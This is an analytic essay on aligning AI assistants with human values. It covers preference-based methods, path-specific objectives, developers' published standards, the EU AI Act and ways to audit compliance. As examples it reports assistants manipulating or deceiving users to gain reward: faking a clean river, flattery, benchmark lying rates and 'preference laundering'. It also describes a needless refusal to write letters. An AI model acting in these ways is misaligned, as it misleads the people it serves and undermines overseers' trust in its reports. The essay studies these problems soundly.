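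In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values to see how far researchers rely on preferences. They found that 79% of the papers neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values, and 87% used some form of utility maximisation. Only about one in ten specified whose values they meant.

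Some of this is unsurprising given the sample. Smart and colleagues collected work from 2016 to 2024 that cited four well-known papers, most of them about RLHF, and they acknowledge that utility maximisation is built into RLHF. Their readers also disagreed a good deal. They report average agreement of around 85%, but the fifteen questions in their own table average about 70%. Two readers agreed 75% of the time on whether a paper defined values at all, which is only modestly better than chance given how lopsided the answers were. The review is good evidence that one influential line of research takes preferences for granted, but it doesn't cover the whole field.

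In several proposals, the assistant would record more than a ranking. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues model a person as first evaluating the options by separate standards, then weighing those standards against each other where she can, and then acting. In the river example, the assistant would keep separate records of how each plan affects swimmers, fish and her savings, and would detect when she hadn't decided how to trade them off.

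In 2024, Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman proposed collecting such information through *moral graph elicitation*. A language model interviews people about how an assistant should handle a difficult request and helps them describe the value behind their answer. Participants then judge which of two values is the wiser guide in that situation. In 2025, Edelman and a larger group argued for models of value that can separate lasting values from passing wants, and for applying them to institutions as well as AI systems. A developer could learn from these methods why the woman cares about the river, which a thumbs-up can't show. But a language model that suggests wording can also influence the answer, so a developer should check whether people give similar answers to a human interviewer.

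### Rules that forbid some means

A developer can add rules without waiting for a better theory of value. The assistant can still try to satisfy the woman's preferences, but it discards any plan that breaks a rule, however much that plan would please her, and chooses among the rest.

This can work even if her ratings are no more accurate than before. In the earlier river example, filtering beats paying the contractor by 4.6 to 2.76, but if a rule removes the filter, paying the contractor scores highest. If she also knows that the assistant never filters her view, she can trust that a river that looks clean is clean, and the score for paying the contractor rises to 3.6.

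A ban on false statements forbids an assistant to invent test results but allows it to pass on only the reports from upstream of the factory outfall. An honesty rule for a system that selects and summarises information must therefore also cover misleading omissions. A ban on manipulation must be broader still, because an assistant can wear someone down with true statements.

### Giving no credit for influence

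Another option is to leave the forbidden plans available but remove the reward for them. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) does this with *causal influence diagrams*, which show how an agent's actions affect its reward. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) showed that, for a single decision, an agent can have an incentive to control something only if a path of arrows in the diagram runs from its action, through that thing, to its reward.

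Three paths lead to the woman's rating:

```
action → water → her view → rating
action → her view → rating           (filtering)
action → her standard → rating       (persuasion)
```

An ordinary system gets credit for all three. A *path-specific objective* counts only the effects along chosen paths, here the one through the water. To score a plan, the developer first chooses a default action, such as doing nothing. The developer then calculates what her rating would be if the water were as the plan leaves it, but the glasses and her standard were as they would have been under the default. Suppose persuasion would lead her to rate a brown river as highly as she now rates a clean one.

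| What the assistant does | Score counting all paths | Score counting only the path through the water |
|---|---|---|
| Pays the contractor | 2.76 | 2.76 |
| Filters her view | 4.6 | 0 |
| Persuades her that brown water is fine | 4.6 | 0 |
| Does nothing | 0 | 0 |

The assistant can still filter and persuade, but it gains nothing by doing so. It could, however, earn credit by cleaning only the stretch where she walks, because that works by changing the water.

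The result depends on which arrows the developer cuts. Farquhar and colleagues' general method cuts every arrow by which the agent could affect a *delicate* part of the world, meaning one that is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate. If the developer treated her whole view as delicate, the method would also remove the water's effect on it. Every plan would then score the same, and the assistant would have no reason to clean the river. The result also depends on the default. If the default were an assistant that always filters, every plan would score 4.6.

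Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to estimate what would have happened to the delicate part. A developer can simulate a trusted default policy, assume a rule for how the delicate part normally changes, or hold it at a recorded value. A recorded value is simple to use, but never updating it would produce lock-in.

A test of path-specific objectives uses a simulated agent that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1 point. A short path earns 10, but a person is standing in the way, and the agent can push him into a river. An ordinary agent pushes him. An agent with a path-specific objective takes the long path, because its score is calculated as if he stays where he is. If he falls in for some other reason, it takes the short path, so it can respond to changes without trying to cause them.

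In a second simulation, systems recommended articles to users who became more interested in whatever they saw. Path-specific objectives slowed the change in users' tastes with no meaningful loss of accuracy. But tastes still drifted, as they did to some extent even when the recommendations were random. A system with no incentive to change users' tastes can still change them as a side effect, so the method is safe only if such unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. For example, an assistant that talks to someone every day could change her values by accident.

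Applying this to a real assistant would be much harder. A developer could keep the unedited camera feed to check what the glasses would have shown, but nobody can record what the woman would have cared about after ten years without the assistant. Farquhar and colleagues note that effects over several steps generally can't be identified from experiments without further assumptions. Someone also has to decide which parts of a person are delicate, which is a moral question.

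### What developers have written

Developers already publish standards for their assistants. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the behaviour and values that Anthropic wants from Claude, and Anthropic uses it in training. Under the constitution, Claude should almost never lie or actively deceive, whether through white lies or through true but selective statements that create false impressions. It should also not influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their reasoning, and should treat it as a warning sign if it would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone. The constitution accepts reliance on Claude if the person would endorse it on reflection, as when someone wants working code but doesn't want to learn programming.

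OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec, which OpenAI calls its "formal framework for model behavior" in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). In the expanded version of February 2025, OpenAI told the assistant not to flatter users or agree with them all the time. The Decoder reported that OpenAI wanted future models to act like "a firm sounding board that users can bounce ideas off of". In the same version, OpenAI also forbade the assistant to steer users towards an agenda of its own, including by leaving out relevant facts or viewpoints.

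Both documents therefore cover misleading selection of information as well as false statements, and the doctored water reports would violate either one. The constitution's test for reliance goes further because it depends on the person's considered preferences, so it reflects what people care about more closely but is harder to apply to someone whose information comes from the assistant.

There is less evidence about whether the assistants comply. OpenAI released its sycophantic update to GPT-4o about two months after publishing the rule against flattery. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* had given early results on how well OpenAI's models followed the document, but the rule and a general test of adherence evidently didn't prevent the failure. Anthropic concedes in the constitution that Claude's behaviour "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals", and promises to report the gaps.

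Outside tests have had mixed results. *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark of manipulation in multi-turn conversations, found that instructions to be objective and respect users' autonomy tended to reduce manipulation, while instructions to push users towards a particular outcome led models to use more emotional pressure. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) found that sentences that only restated an assistant's goal had little effect in four tasks, and treats incentives that change the payoff as a separate case. In one task, Claude Opus 4.7 lied about 12% of the time, the lowest rate of the reasoning models tested. Lying within an assigned task is different from lying to a user who trusts the assistant, but the rate is hard to reconcile with a standard of almost never lying.

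*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures how often a model uses manipulative techniques separately from how far it changes people's beliefs and behaviour, since tests that score only a model's words can't show whether anyone was misled. Its experiments cover public policy, finance and health, with participants in the United States, Britain and India. A developer needs both measures because a failed attempt at manipulation still breaks a rule against it, and an assistant can mislead people without using any recognisable technique.

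### What European law prohibits

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The distortion must lead someone to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm to them or others. A companion rule, with the same harm condition, covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation.

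The faked river would probably qualify if the woman let her grandchildren swim because the water looked clean, and swimming was likely to make them seriously ill. It might not qualify if she only enjoyed her walks and stopped writing to the council. A preference can go unmet for years without leading to a harmful decision that a court could identify, so the law doesn't cover most false satisfaction. That limit is reasonable for a ban backed by heavy fines, but a developer could stay within it and still deceive people a great deal.

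Purpose is also hard to establish when training produced the behaviour and nobody planned it. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests inferring a system's intention from its designer, its product, its user or its foreseeable effects. Foreseeable effects seem the most useful for assistants trained on approval, since developers now have good reason to expect such training to produce flattery.

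### Who decides, and what the words mean

A rule about means is less intrusive than it may seem, because it doesn't tell the woman what to want. Someone might object that it is still paternalistic, since the developer refuses to let the assistant tell her that the river is clean whatever its condition, even if she wants to hear that. But she can ask for a story about a clean river, or ask to hear nothing about the water, and the assistant can do either without deceiving her.

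The objection is stronger against norms that rely on what she would endorse on reflection. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) warns that training a system on a crude model of people's reflective preferences could undermine the autonomy it was meant to protect. For example, an assistant might refuse to write her letters because it predicts that she would rather learn to write them herself. The refusal would be a nuisance, and the prediction might be wrong.

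Developers currently write most of the norms. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, observed that whoever controls the document's highest level of authority can change the other rules. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want negotiated standards, and recognise that these would need political institutions as well as technical work. Until those institutions exist, role-based alignment in practice means that a company decides what a good assistant is, and that company has a commercial interest in people continuing to use the assistant.

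People who accept the norms can still disagree about what they cover. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards an objective hidden from them. This definition might not cover an assistant that flatters people because training rewarded flattery, since the assistant may have no hidden objective in the ordinary sense. Farquhar and colleagues define intention differently, so that a system influences something intentionally if it has an incentive to influence it and does so. By that standard, flattery that raises the assistant's reward by changing what users believe would count as intentional influence. A developer could therefore report very different rates of manipulation for the same assistant depending on which definition it used.

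### Checking whether an assistant complies

An assistant's conduct is often easier to check than the state of the world. A rule of honesty would seem to bring back the original problem if the woman could only ask her assistant whether it had passed on every report, because she would have to trust its answer. But an auditor can compare the reports the laboratory sent with the ones she received, without going near the river. For the glasses, the auditor can compare the camera feed with the display. These checks work only if the assistant can't edit the records, and they don't detect the laboratory's own mistakes.

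Persuasion is harder to audit because a transcript doesn't show which objections the assistant left out, even if every statement in it is true. An assistant rewarded in training for answers that look honest to raters may also learn to admit small faults while hiding larger ones, so developers have to base some of the scoring on facts the assistant can't influence.

### The preferentist reply

A preferentist can accept every rule in this section and still ask what makes each one good. On this view, the reason an assistant should not fake the river is that people don't want fake rivers. If nobody minded being deceived, it would be hard to say what the honesty rule was for. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues come close to granting this when they say that a rule letting copyright holders veto the use of their work could be justified by mutual respect, or simply as a policy that everyone would prefer on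 reflection. They still use preferences as evidence about people's values.

Preferentists can also reject the idea that everyone needs the same norms. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for learning what each person wants. One person may want blunt criticism of her poems and another only encouragement, and they don't need to negotiate a shared norm. But learning personal preferences also gives an assistant more to exploit, and the paper warns of "preference laundering", in which a system gradually gives users wants that serve its own objectives and then satisfies them.

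The reply is largely right about what justifies norms, but it doesn't follow that an assistant should judge case by case whether a person would mind a breach. People who value honesty usually want an assistant that is reliably honest, and an assistant that deceived them whenever it predicted they would consent would not be reliably honest. A preferentist can therefore support a fixed rule for the same reason people sign contracts, which is to be able to count on something later.

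The two sides still disagree about what should happen when preferences change. Suppose ten years of conversation have made most users happy to have their surroundings edited without their knowledge, and they vote to drop the honesty rule. If norms should follow people's current preferences, the developer should drop it. A preferentist can reject this conclusion by counting only preferences that people formed with accurate information and without covert influence. But that restriction is itself a norm about how an assistant may treat people, and the developer would have to enforce it before it could use anyone's preferences to tell whether they wanted it.
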